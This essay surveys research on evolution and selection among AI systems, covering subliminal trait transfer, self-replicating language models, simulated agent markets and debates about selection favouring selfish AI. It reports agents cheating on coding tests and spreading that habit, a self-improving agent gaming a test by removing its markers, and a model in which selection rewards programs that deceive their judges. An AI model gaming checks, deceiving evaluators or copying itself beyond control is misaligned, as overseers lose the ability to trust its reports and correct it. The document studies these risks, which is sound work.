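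Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, so it does not require LoRA. They also tested whether the teacher and student had to be the same model. The table shows how often a student became more likely than any control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and how much more likely it became in those cases. The control students had learned from numbers produced by a model without the preference.

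| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Hidden inheritance is therefore possible between unrelated models but usually weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none from the model OLMo to the model Qwen, which chose cats 2.0% of the time before training and 1.2% after. But preferences passed between different models more consistently when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of the numbers it generated.

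The researchers also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. So how often the teacher uses each number can carry part of the preference. Someone who read the training text to check what the student would inherit could easily miss this. But most of this evidence comes from fairly small models and concerns which animals they prefer, and more important traits may not transfer in the same way.

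### Prompts, scaffolds and habits

A system prompt is text, so copying it exactly takes almost no effort, and anyone who can edit it can introduce a variation. Small variations can greatly change how agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

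The same prompt can also produce different behaviour in different models, so an exact copy may not pass on the behaviour that made the original successful.

An agent scaffold consists mostly of program code, which copies just as exactly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system built by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, a coding agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The system keeps working versions in an archive and picks the parents of later versions from it. The weights of the underlying model stay the same. Testing accounts for much of the cost of a new version. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that the language model in such systems produces the mutations but does not itself reproduce. These mutations differ from those in Luria and Delbrück's bacteria because the model proposes changes meant to improve the agent.

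Agents can also pick up habits from one another while their weights stay fixed. Vaid's 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, many of them in teams that shared a record of their members' work. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code, so the agents passed on the method of cheating rather than the exact code.

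Cheats spread even when they were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Models also responded differently to cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival model did.

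The habit spread easily between agents at work but hardly at all to their successors. Among agents that went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it if their earlier record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if that record was empty. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. After Vaid planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Such a habit might last longer if developers trained later models on the agents' accepted work.

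### Too many errors and too few

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much copying error a population can withstand. Suppose that the best sequence leaves *σ* times as many copies as any other, and that a share *Q* of its copies are exact. If mutants almost never change back, and the best sequence makes up a share *x* of the population, its share in the next generation is

*x*′ = *σQx*/(1 − *x* + *σx*).

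When *x* is small, this is close to *σQx*. The best sequence can therefore remain in the population only if *σQ* is greater than 1. If it has *L* letters and each copies correctly with probability *q*, then *Q* = *q*ᴸ, and the condition becomes

*L* < ln *σ*/(−ln *q*).

If the best sequence leaves twice as many copies as its rivals and one letter in a thousand is miscopied, the error threshold is about 690 letters. Above that length, the best sequence is lost among its own mutants, even though it is still the fittest. Halving the error rate would double the limit, as would raising the advantage from twofold to fourfold. Doubling the limit again by raising the advantage would require a sixteenfold advantage.

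Perfect copying, by contrast, produces no new variants. If a population starts with several different weight files and people copy some more than others, selection can still change how common each one is, but it stops once a single file has replaced the rest.

### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

Hintze set out five ways in which a language model could reproduce, and tested three of them.

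| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | All the weights | None | Copying a file | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
| Retrain from a "genome" | A short program | Errors in writing out the program | Training a small model | Evolves |
| Copy and mutate the weights | Altered weights | Random changes to the weights | Copying a file | Dies out, freezes or stalls |
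| Teach the offspring | A program and some knowledge | Errors in writing out text | Days of computing | Copies the program well but the knowledge poorly |
| Copy and fine-tune | Weights and a collection of training texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

In the second method, the genome is a program that builds a new language model and trains it to write out the same program. The computer runs whatever the new model writes, and the cycle repeats. Because the model chooses each character partly at random, it sometimes makes copying errors, which are the mutations.

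Hintze followed one lineage for three generations. Each parent produced 20 offspring, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 all had fatal mutations, since almost any change to such a compact program breaks it. A parent with *R* offspring therefore has 43*R*/60 that can reproduce, on average. The lineage can keep itself going only if this number is greater than 1, so it needs

*R* > 60/43, or about 1.4 offspring per parent.

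Eigen's condition gives the same figure for *σ*, the advantage the original would need over mutants that could reproduce. Here the mutants leave no offspring, so the original does not have to outcompete them, but it must still replace itself. It also needs some margin against chance losses. Even if every parent had two offspring, a lineage starting from one parent would have a (17/43)² chance of dying out, or about 16%.

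The program was 1,791 characters long, so if errors occurred independently, about one character in 5,400 was miscopied. At that rate, fewer than 4% of copies of a program ten times as long would be exact, and each parent would need about 28 offspring to average one exact copy.

Mutations can be harmless. Hintze added comments to the program, text that the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs." and stayed that way in later copies. All 20 of its children inherited the error, and so did all 20 children of one of those children.

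To test whether selection could improve copying, Hintze designed a poor replicator that copied itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. A population of 100 competed for 16 generations, and each member had the same amount of computation for training itself and producing offspring. The share of exact copies rose to 92%, mostly through one mutation that enlarged the network and another that made it learn faster. In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents by how little computation their training used. A mutant that hardly trained at all took 99 of the 100 places as a parent, and the population died out in the next generation because the mutant's offspring could not reproduce.

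Another lineage evolved to perform a simple task, moving a simulated agent to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The genome included 64 letters that controlled the agent, and the model's training made it vary those letters much more often than the rest. At each step, Hintze's program favoured the offspring that scored best, and the lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps. But text that was not under selection decayed. In a different lineage, a story carried in the genome shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282 within 300 steps.

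### How selection can switch off mutation

In the third method, the model writes a program that copies its weights and changes a few of them at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, and selected models by their performance on the same block-catching task. Average accuracy among the models that could still reproduce rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them.

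Twelve other populations at that rate stopped mutating and so could no longer evolve. In nearly all their working members, the line of code that changed the weights had turned into a comment, so the models copied themselves perfectly.

Suppose mutation kills one child in ten. Selection would then favour a variant that never mutates, because it leaves ten surviving children for every nine that the others leave. The ratio of this variant to the others grows by a factor of 10/9 each generation, so it rises from 1% of the population to 99% in about 87 generations. Mutations that might have helped the population a thousand generations later don't affect this rise.

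Selection also tends to lower mutation rates in organisms, but drift and the resources that accurate copying requires keep them above zero. In a computer program, the mutation rate can fall to zero. Hintze tried to prevent that by assigning zero fitness to offspring identical to their parents, and all 80 populations in that test died out.

These results are poor evidence about ordinary fine-tuned models. Hintze's models had about 11,000 weights and mutated randomly, while fine-tuning changes weights in directions that improve performance on a set of examples. Most mutations that altered the program also altered its copying code, which was larger than its task code. The successful block-catching lineage avoided that problem by varying mostly in the part that controlled the agent.

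### Why large models cannot yet reproduce by teaching

A large model contains far more knowledge than can fit in a short program, so in the fourth method the parent generates a lot of text, and a new model with random weights learns to match the parent's predictions on it. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights and is one of the smallest language models with broad knowledge.

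After training on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the child copied its genome well. Of 16 offspring genomes, 13 worked, and 11 of those were exact copies. But on seven standard tests, the child had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with 79 for the parent. It copied its parent's predictions least well on text unlike what the parent writes unprompted, so further generations would probably lose more.

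Training this child took about three days on a consumer graphics card, or two on a more powerful chip. Hintze estimates that training on 10 billion tokens would give a child about two thirds of its parent's knowledge, but that training 100 such children on one consumer card would take four and a half years. A grandchild trained on less text had no working offspring.

Qwen3-0.6B could not write a genome by itself, so Hintze had to train it to produce one. The smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times larger, and training a copy of that model would take much more computing power. Cheaper hardware and better methods may reduce this obstacle, which is also smaller for AI companies because they have far more computing power and can add human-written data.

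### Models, lineages, prompts or services?

The unit of selection is whatever has inherited differences that affect how often it gets copied. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as that unit. A single model changes many times during training without leaving offspring, as an embryo does, so Dalla Riva treats training as development. Selection acts later, when people copy, fine-tune, distil or abandon finished models.

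This counts as Darwinian only if the lineages roughly meet Lewontin's conditions, so models that do better in use must be more likely to become parents. Dalla Riva adds that training and selection may reward different things. Whether a mathematical argument is valid may have little effect on which word comes next, so training a model to predict the next word may barely reward it for telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But people who want correct answers may keep the lineages that can tell them apart. Dalla Riva compares this to the Baldwin effect, in which learning within a lifetime affects what selection favours over generations.

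Dalla Riva offers this as a framework for experiments and does not claim that the commercial market meets its conditions. The framework's predictions could fail if a model's success depended strongly on which other models were available, or if the tasks people wanted done changed quickly, and both seem likely in a real market.

The comparison with development also fits some channels better than others. It fits Hintze's second method very well, because each offspring grows from a short program, much as an animal grows from an egg. A fine-tuned model instead starts with its parent's finished weights and so inherits what the parent learned, as if a trained sheepdog's puppies were born knowing how to herd.

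People also don't always choose or copy whole models. A company can replace the model behind a service and keep the service's name, prompt and scaffold, or move a prompt from one service to another. What selection favours depends on which parts people copy together. Suppose prompt P works well only with model 1 and prompt Q only with model 2, and people copy well-matched services twice as often as mismatched ones. If people copy whole services, the matched pairs replace the mismatched ones. If all four parts are equally common and people combine them at random, P and Q do equally well on average, so selection favours neither. The same thing happened with the genes that worked only in certain combinations.

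So a service can be a unit of selection if people copy it whole, and a prompt can be one if people copy it separately, with the model as part of the prompt's environment. A cheat could also be a unit if some cheats spread more readily than others. The agents in Vaid's networks had no offspring, but the cheat still spread among them. If a cheat made a service less reliable, customers might drop the service while the cheat was still spreading inside it. Selection among cheats would then favour the cheat, while selection among services would work against it. The same conflict occurs with mouse genes that get into more than their share of sperm but make some males sterile.

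## Experiments and models of selection among AI agents

System prompts are easy to copy and vary, so researchers can put them under selection in an experiment. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with AI agents that answered arithmetic questions for money.

### A market for arithmetic

Each run began with 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, which the model had produced by rewriting one plain prompt in different ways. In each round, they all got the same problem, multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

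Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost one unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. The model then rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt.

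The researchers did not tell the agents or the model that rewrote the prompts about these rules. The agents got no feedback and remembered nothing between rounds, so they could not work out which behavior the rules rewarded.

In a control experiment without money, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with agents whose prompts were rewritten versions of randomly chosen prompts. The table shows averages over ten runs of each kind.

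| | Accuracy market | Token market | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37%, 94% | 37%, 10% | 38%, 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312, 443 | 309, 160 | 310, 383 |
| Founding prompts with surviving descendants | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of final agents in the largest family | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Selection was severe at first in both markets. In the accuracy market, an agent that was right 37% of the time lost about 215 units a round and would probably go bankrupt within five rounds. It needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the token market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round. The average agent there was still losing 60 units a round when the runs stopped, so the population had not finished adapting.

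### Why accuracy fell when nobody had priced it

The token market did not penalize correct answers, but this model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 in the control, so selection did not create it.

Biologists call characteristics that change together in this way correlated traits. Selection for short answers in the token market therefore also lowered accuracy. In the Price equation, the selection term for accuracy is the covariance between accuracy and how many copies an agent's prompt leaves. That covariance was negative because the agents that wrote least left the most copies and tended to be less accurate, even though no agent gained anything by being wrong.

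The prompts show how the populations adapted. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". On the selected-effects theory, the function of an instruction to stay silent is to save tokens, and the wrong answers are a side effect, like the thumping sound of a heart. None of these agents was trying to cheat anyone, though a customer might feel cheated by answers that are wrong nine times in ten.

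Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose two traits they knew were linked, so the collapse is not very surprising. The worry is about links nobody knows of in advance. They mention that training models to write insecure code also made them misbehave in unrelated ways. In a real market, customers who checked the answers would soon drop a silent calculator. But many tasks are harder to check than arithmetic, and nearly every AI service has some reason to save tokens.

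### What the control adds

Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67% without any selection. The increase was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it was large. The most likely explanation is that the model tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them, and elaborate prompts led to more written working. This kind of change belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

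The accuracy market ended with significantly higher accuracy than the control, but its token use was not significantly higher. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute the rise in accuracy to selection, but not the rise in token use. If anything, the comparison understates the effect of selection on accuracy. The control replaced two agents a round and the accuracy market only 0.74 on average, so rewriting had less opportunity to raise accuracy in the market. The fall to 10% in the token market is the more convincing result, because selection had to overcome the drift towards longer answers.

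In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. Since most founders were heading for bankruptcy, the few that wrote least could supply nearly all the replacements. The family trees do not show how much of the saving was already in the winning founder's prompt and how much came from later rewriting. Only the later rewriting would be the kind of cumulative selection that can build something new.

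An earlier experiment had no such control. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one player gives some of its resources to another, who receives twice the amount. Players never met the same partner twice, but a donor could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

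Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those using GPT-4o became less generous, and those using Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little reliable change. Even with Claude, two of the five runs failed to produce cooperation. In those two runs, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the runs that succeeded. Cooperation apparently had to start above some threshold, although five runs are too few to be sure.

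Selection may not have caused the changes, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule out such a bias. In the best Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in only six generations. A control with randomly chosen survivors, like the one in the market experiment, would have shown how far generosity drifts without selection.

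The agents in the giving game also knew the rules, including that the best-performing half would survive, so they could reason about what to do. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents compete to survive, and attributes all their behaviour, including cooperation, aggression and hoarding, to what the model had learned before the simulation began. Such prior learning can make the effects of selection hard to identify, because an agent that hoards food after reading that food is scarce may be repeating what people do, whether or not hoarders have left more copies.

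### Users who copy one another

People can spread a kind of agent by imitating each other, even if nobody copies a prompt word for word. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users. Each user had an assistant based on one of three models and instructed to be either "collective" or "selfish". The models had written the assistants' strategies beforehand, first in plain language and then as code.

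The assistants played three games. In the public goods game, players could pay into a fund that doubled the money and shared it among everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone got a benefit if at least half the players contributed. In the common resource game, players harvested a shared resource, such as a forest, which regrew if enough of them held back.

After each set of games, every user compared results with one other user and might copy that user's choice of model and attitude. If the payoffs *π* run from 0 to 1, the chance that user *i* copies user *j* is

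1/(1 + e^(−(*πⱼ* − *πᵢ*))).

This probability is 50% when the two did equally well and 73% when the gap is as large as possible, so success influences the choice but doesn't determine it. Players' models or attitudes also occasionally changed at random. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the players' total payoff on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

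| Game | Players per group | Users choosing "collective" | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Random changes in this simulation favoured neither attitude, so without selection about half the users would have chosen "collective" on average. Imitation therefore pushed cooperation well below half in all the large groups, which left nearly everyone worse off. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but with users copying what works for others instead of assistants having offspring.

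Willis and colleagues think small groups did better in two of the games because some of them consisted entirely of cooperators, who did very well and attracted imitators. A simpler reason also applies in the public goods game. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing is nearly twice as large in the larger group.

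The labels "collective" and "selfish" do not always predict how well a group will do. When the researchers made users much more responsive to success, the share choosing "collective" in the small-group common resource game fell to 12%, but welfare rose to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's "selfish" strategies, which happened to manage the resource well in groups of four, though the large groups still did badly.

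The simulation models selection among a fixed set of strategies, since a user who copied a neighbour got a fresh strategy from the same set. It also leaves out brand loyalty and the difficulty of switching, and Willis and colleagues do not offer it as a forecast. But it shows that assistants can serve their users worse as a group even when every user copies only what seems to serve other users well.

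### When AI systems design their successors

In the experiments above, variation came from rewriting, from new agents' own strategies or from users' occasional changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers programs that design their own successors, where a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its descendants.

Suppose program *m* has fitness *fₘ* and designs program *n* with probability *Qₙₘ*. If *yₘ* is the current amount of program *m*, the amount of *n* in the next generation is

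*yₙ*′ = Σ *Qₙₘfₘyₘ*,

where the sum runs over all the programs that might design *n*. The programs form an endlessly branching tree, and a lineage never returns to an earlier design. In biology, by contrast, a later mutation can often reverse an earlier one.

Mean fitness need not rise in this model. Fisher's theorem does not guarantee a rise when offspring differ greatly from their parents, and a program could design a worse successor, which could then design an even worse one. The long-run outcome depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies per generation, measured over a very long time.

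For example, suppose program A has fitness 3 but designs successors with fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but designs successors with fitness 2. After one generation, A's line has 3 units and B's has 1. A's line then stays at 3 because its exponent is 1, while B's doubles each generation because its exponent is 2. B's line reaches 4 units in the third generation and stays ahead from then on. An AI system that is good at its job but bad at designing successors would be overtaken in the same way.

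Harris proves that mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies like itself. Locked copies preserve a lineage's fitness even if a later redesign is worse. Those of a fitter program multiply faster than those of a less fit one, so if redesign produces something better, its locked copies take over.

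The population ends up consisting almost entirely of programs that no longer change. Hintze's self-copying programs sometimes reached this state by accident and got stuck there. In Harris's model, this state does not harm mean fitness, because some programs can still change and keep searching for better designs.

High fitness is desirable only if people award it for desirable traits. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its ability to deceive the people judging it. If programs inherit the two independently, and the conditions above hold, selection maximizes both. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, an honest program with full capability has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable program that is also fully deceptive has 13. If offspring inherit these traits unchanged, the ratio of deceptive to honest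 programs grows by a factor of 1.3 each generation, or nearly 14 over ten generations.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, including that deception always benefits a program and never interferes with its capability. If people caught some deceivers and cut off their computing power, honest programs might do better. The model also leaves out communication between programs and mergers of different lineages, although developers already merge models. Still, the result holds even if no program wants to deceive, as long as those that mislead their judges get more computing power.

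Harris suggests awarding computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of fooling people, though Harris accepts that programs could still exploit weaknesses in the tests.

### Inheriting what an agent has learned

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. One version got a perfect score on a test for made-up reports of tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use this case to illustrate a more general result about how fast different kinds of evolution proceed and where they lead.

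Their model has two actions and an environment that is in one of two states in each generation. One action succeeds in each state, and only individuals that chose it reproduce. Since every member of a lineage faces the same state, a lineage that always chose the same action would die out the first time that action failed. Dividing the lineage between the actions avoids this, much as some plants keep part of their seed dormant. If action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, a share *f* of the lineage chooses it, and successful individuals have *m* offspring each, the expected logarithm of the lineage's growth factor is

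ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

Growth is highest when *f* = *p*. Lo and Zhao then change *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 and ask how long a population takes to recover 99% of the growth it loses by still behaving as though *p* were 0.4.

| Kind of evolution | How behaviour changes | Average generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Fixed within each lineage, and the better lineage spreads | 145 |
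| Lamarckian | Individuals learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and offspring inherit the result | 22 |
| Agent-directed | An agent first tries one or more variants, keeps the best, then learns as above | 6.2 with one variant, 3.9 with ten |

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figures for the first two. The lost growth is approximately proportional to the square of the gap between actual and ideal behaviour, so recovering 99% of it means closing nine tenths of the gap. Under Darwinian evolution, one individual in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour, and its lineage must grow to nine tenths of the population. The lineage's advantage raises the natural logarithm of its odds (its share of the population divided by everyone else's) by an average of 0.081 per generation, so this takes ln(9 × 9,999)/0.081, or about 141 generations. Under Lamarckian evolution, the gap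 shrinks by a tenth each generation, so closing nine tenths of it takes 22 generations, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1.

"Lamarckian" refers to the old idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, as fine-tuned models do. "Agent-directed" means the agent also chooses how many variants to try. If trying variants uses no resources, trying more is always faster. If it does use resources, the best number is limited, and smaller for hard problems because each attempt achieves less.

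Learning is not always faster than selection. If learning closed only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution would need 223 generations. Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant moves in the right direction, so a search may gain little but never does harm. The speed of agent-directed evolution in their model is therefore partly a result of how they set up the problem.

They do examine what happens when the evaluator has the wrong target. The agent then approaches that target as quickly as it would the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Its measured performance keeps improving while part of the real loss remains.

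Selection on actual results can eventually correct the error if another lineage already behaves correctly, but this may take a long time. If the evaluator aims for 0.55 instead of 0.6, the correct lineage's advantage is only about 0.005 per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, that lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population. A small mistake in the target can therefore last longer than a large one, because it gives the correct lineage a smaller advantage.

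*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a companion model of when selection would favour AI systems that help people. Helping uses resources that an AI lineage could have used to copy itself. But systems with the same weights and computers may all fail together, and people may choose to restore those that have helped them. Selection can then favour helping as a kind of insurance, without any AI system intending to cooperate. The advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems have helped, or if the systems learn to restore themselves.

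### Adapted populations and agents with goals

In the token market, ten populations that started with different prompts all moved towards shorter answers. The populations changed because some agents went bankrupt and others supplied the prompts for their replacements. The agents were not trying to save money, since none had any information about money and each kept the same prompt for as long as it lasted.

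One could test the silent calculators by making tokens free, much as Dickinson tested rats with food they had learned to dislike. An agent trying to save money would no longer have a reason to be brief, at least if it learned about the change. A silent calculator would stay silent, because the instruction to be silent is in its prompt. Its silence is therefore more like a habit than a plan, although the underlying model may be able to plan in other tasks.

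The other works do not show selection producing lasting goals either. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to end up with as many resources as possible, so that goal came from the instructions. Harris treats the design of a successor as a mechanical result of running a program and considers talk of the program's intentions unhelpful. Lo and Zhao's self-improving agent comes closer to pursuing a goal, since it corrects its own behaviour step by step, but its target comes from the evaluator.

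An adapted population can also be slow to cope with a new situation when its members have no goal of their own. If the researchers had suddenly made tokens free and started fining wrong answers, the silent calculators would have kept answering without writing out any working until they went bankrupt.

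## Would an AI tool ecosystem evolve goals of its own?

Silent calculators took over the token market although no agent in it wanted to save money. Unlike in a real market, though, the researchers wrote all the rules. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and armies would put AI agents under natural selection, which would favour selfish agents, and that people could lose control of them as a result.

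### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks first argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection, and this part of his argument is fairly safe. AI systems vary because a bank, an army and a private user want different things from them. They pass on traits because developers adjust existing systems or reuse their designs and data, and one agent can imitate another. They also spread at different rates because people copy the ones that work well.

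The next premise is that selection favours whatever helps a system spread, including traits nobody asked for. An AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. If two systems do the same job but a company's daily work depends on one of them, the company is more likely to switch off the other. An agent with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught. Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish in this sense, but the definition is wide enough to include a mechanical loom too.

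The last premise is that competition keeps people from stepping in. A company that makes a person approve every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Hendrycks imagines wartime leaders who are certain to lose if they hold back their autonomous weapons. They might well use the weapons even if they put the chance of losing control of them at 10%.

Hendrycks also doubts that the mechanisms behind cooperation in animals would protect people. Relatedness between a person and an AI is roughly zero, so under Hamilton's rule selection would not favour an AI that helped a person if doing so reduced its own reproduction. Returning favours works only while people have something to offer, but they do as long as they decide which systems to copy, because a system's fitness is the number of copies made of it. Much of the argument therefore depends on how long people keep that power.

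### Who controls the copying

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people. Selection worked against selfishness because people controlled reproduction. Such control is the usual test of domestication, and by that test house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

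Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. His premises use Lewontin's broad meaning, which includes dog breeding, while his conclusion about selfishness depends on a narrower one in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Hendrycks had set the difference aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. A population can evolve either way, but whether someone is choosing greatly affects which traits evolve.

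They also argue that AI is far from a paradigm case in Godfrey-Smith's scheme. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most variation probably comes from designers, who can make large changes at once. Most importantly, in their view, people with some foresight do the selecting. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will evolve as bacteria do. It is a weaker reason to expect that people will keep control of AI, because directed changes can also make evolution faster, as they did in Lo and Zhao's model. Domesticated AI could also be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems for killing, much as people have bred dogs for fighting.

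Whether competition takes the choice out of people's hands is harder to judge. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, as has nuclear power. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline passengers have a strong interest in safety because their own lives are at risk, whereas a company that buys an AI agent to write misleading advertisements isn't the one being misled.

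Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas general-purpose AI can cause harm in a great many ways and its makers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked. But they also mention that new potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous, which somewhat supports the opposing view.

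Darwin described what he called unconscious selection, which falls between planned breeding and blind natural selection. People who keep the animals they like best can change a breed without meaning to. Selection for accuracy in the token market was unconscious in this sense, because the researchers set a price on tokens but not on right answers. People can therefore control all the copying and still end up with traits they never chose.

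### Tools without a life to lose

Eric Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that comparing AI systems with organisms misleads people. Every animal comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so its abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. In AI development, selection acts on weights, designs, data and training procedures. Developers keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about, and an individual system's survival is not one of those tasks.

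It is often unclear what would survive in an AI tool ecosystem. One application may start dozens of models for a single job and discard them afterwards. Copies of a system can also share updates based on what each one encounters in use, so knowledge can accumulate even if no single copy lasts.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had already proposed thinking of advanced AI as a comprehensive set of services instead of the mind of a single agent. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about that work, gives the example of a future Google Translate that is better than any human translator and can handle complicated puns in several languages, but is still a translation app. For large projects, Drexler suggests that some models could draw up plans for people to choose from, others could carry out separate steps with limited money and authority, and others could check the results.

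Drexler accepts that AI systems can act as if they wanted to survive. Language models learn from text written by people who want to stay alive and get ahead, and training by reward can also produce goal-directed behaviour. Drexler calls this agency "contingent" because it depends on choices that developers can change. In animals, by contrast, the need to survive and reproduce shaped all their other traits.

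This account of training is convincing, but selection continues after training ends. Companies keep some finished services and drop others, and people copy whole prompts and scaffolds. In the arithmetic market, whole agents went bankrupt. Selection can therefore act on complete tools as well as on their weights. Even so, it favors the tools that people copy most, and switching off one copy of a tool may hardly affect how many copies people make.

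Drexler also argues that anyone who thinks capable AI must become dangerous has to show that every version would, so a single safe way of organizing it is enough to prove them wrong. That works against the claim that danger is inevitable, but in an ecosystem the outcome depends on which designs people copy. If agents with wide powers earn more than bounded services, bounded services may become rare even if they are safe.

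Drexler worries most that AI tools will be selected for pleasing people. Social media companies chose algorithms that kept users engaged, and those algorithms led to addiction and polarization. AI tools could likewise become very good at giving people what they seem to want, even if no tool had the goal of surviving.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 *PNAS* published a dispute about how close AI is to escaping human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection depends on success in an open environment and human control erodes. They suggest that evolving AI could cause a new major transition in evolution, comparable to the origin of complex cells. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight earlier major transitions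 in nearly four billion years.

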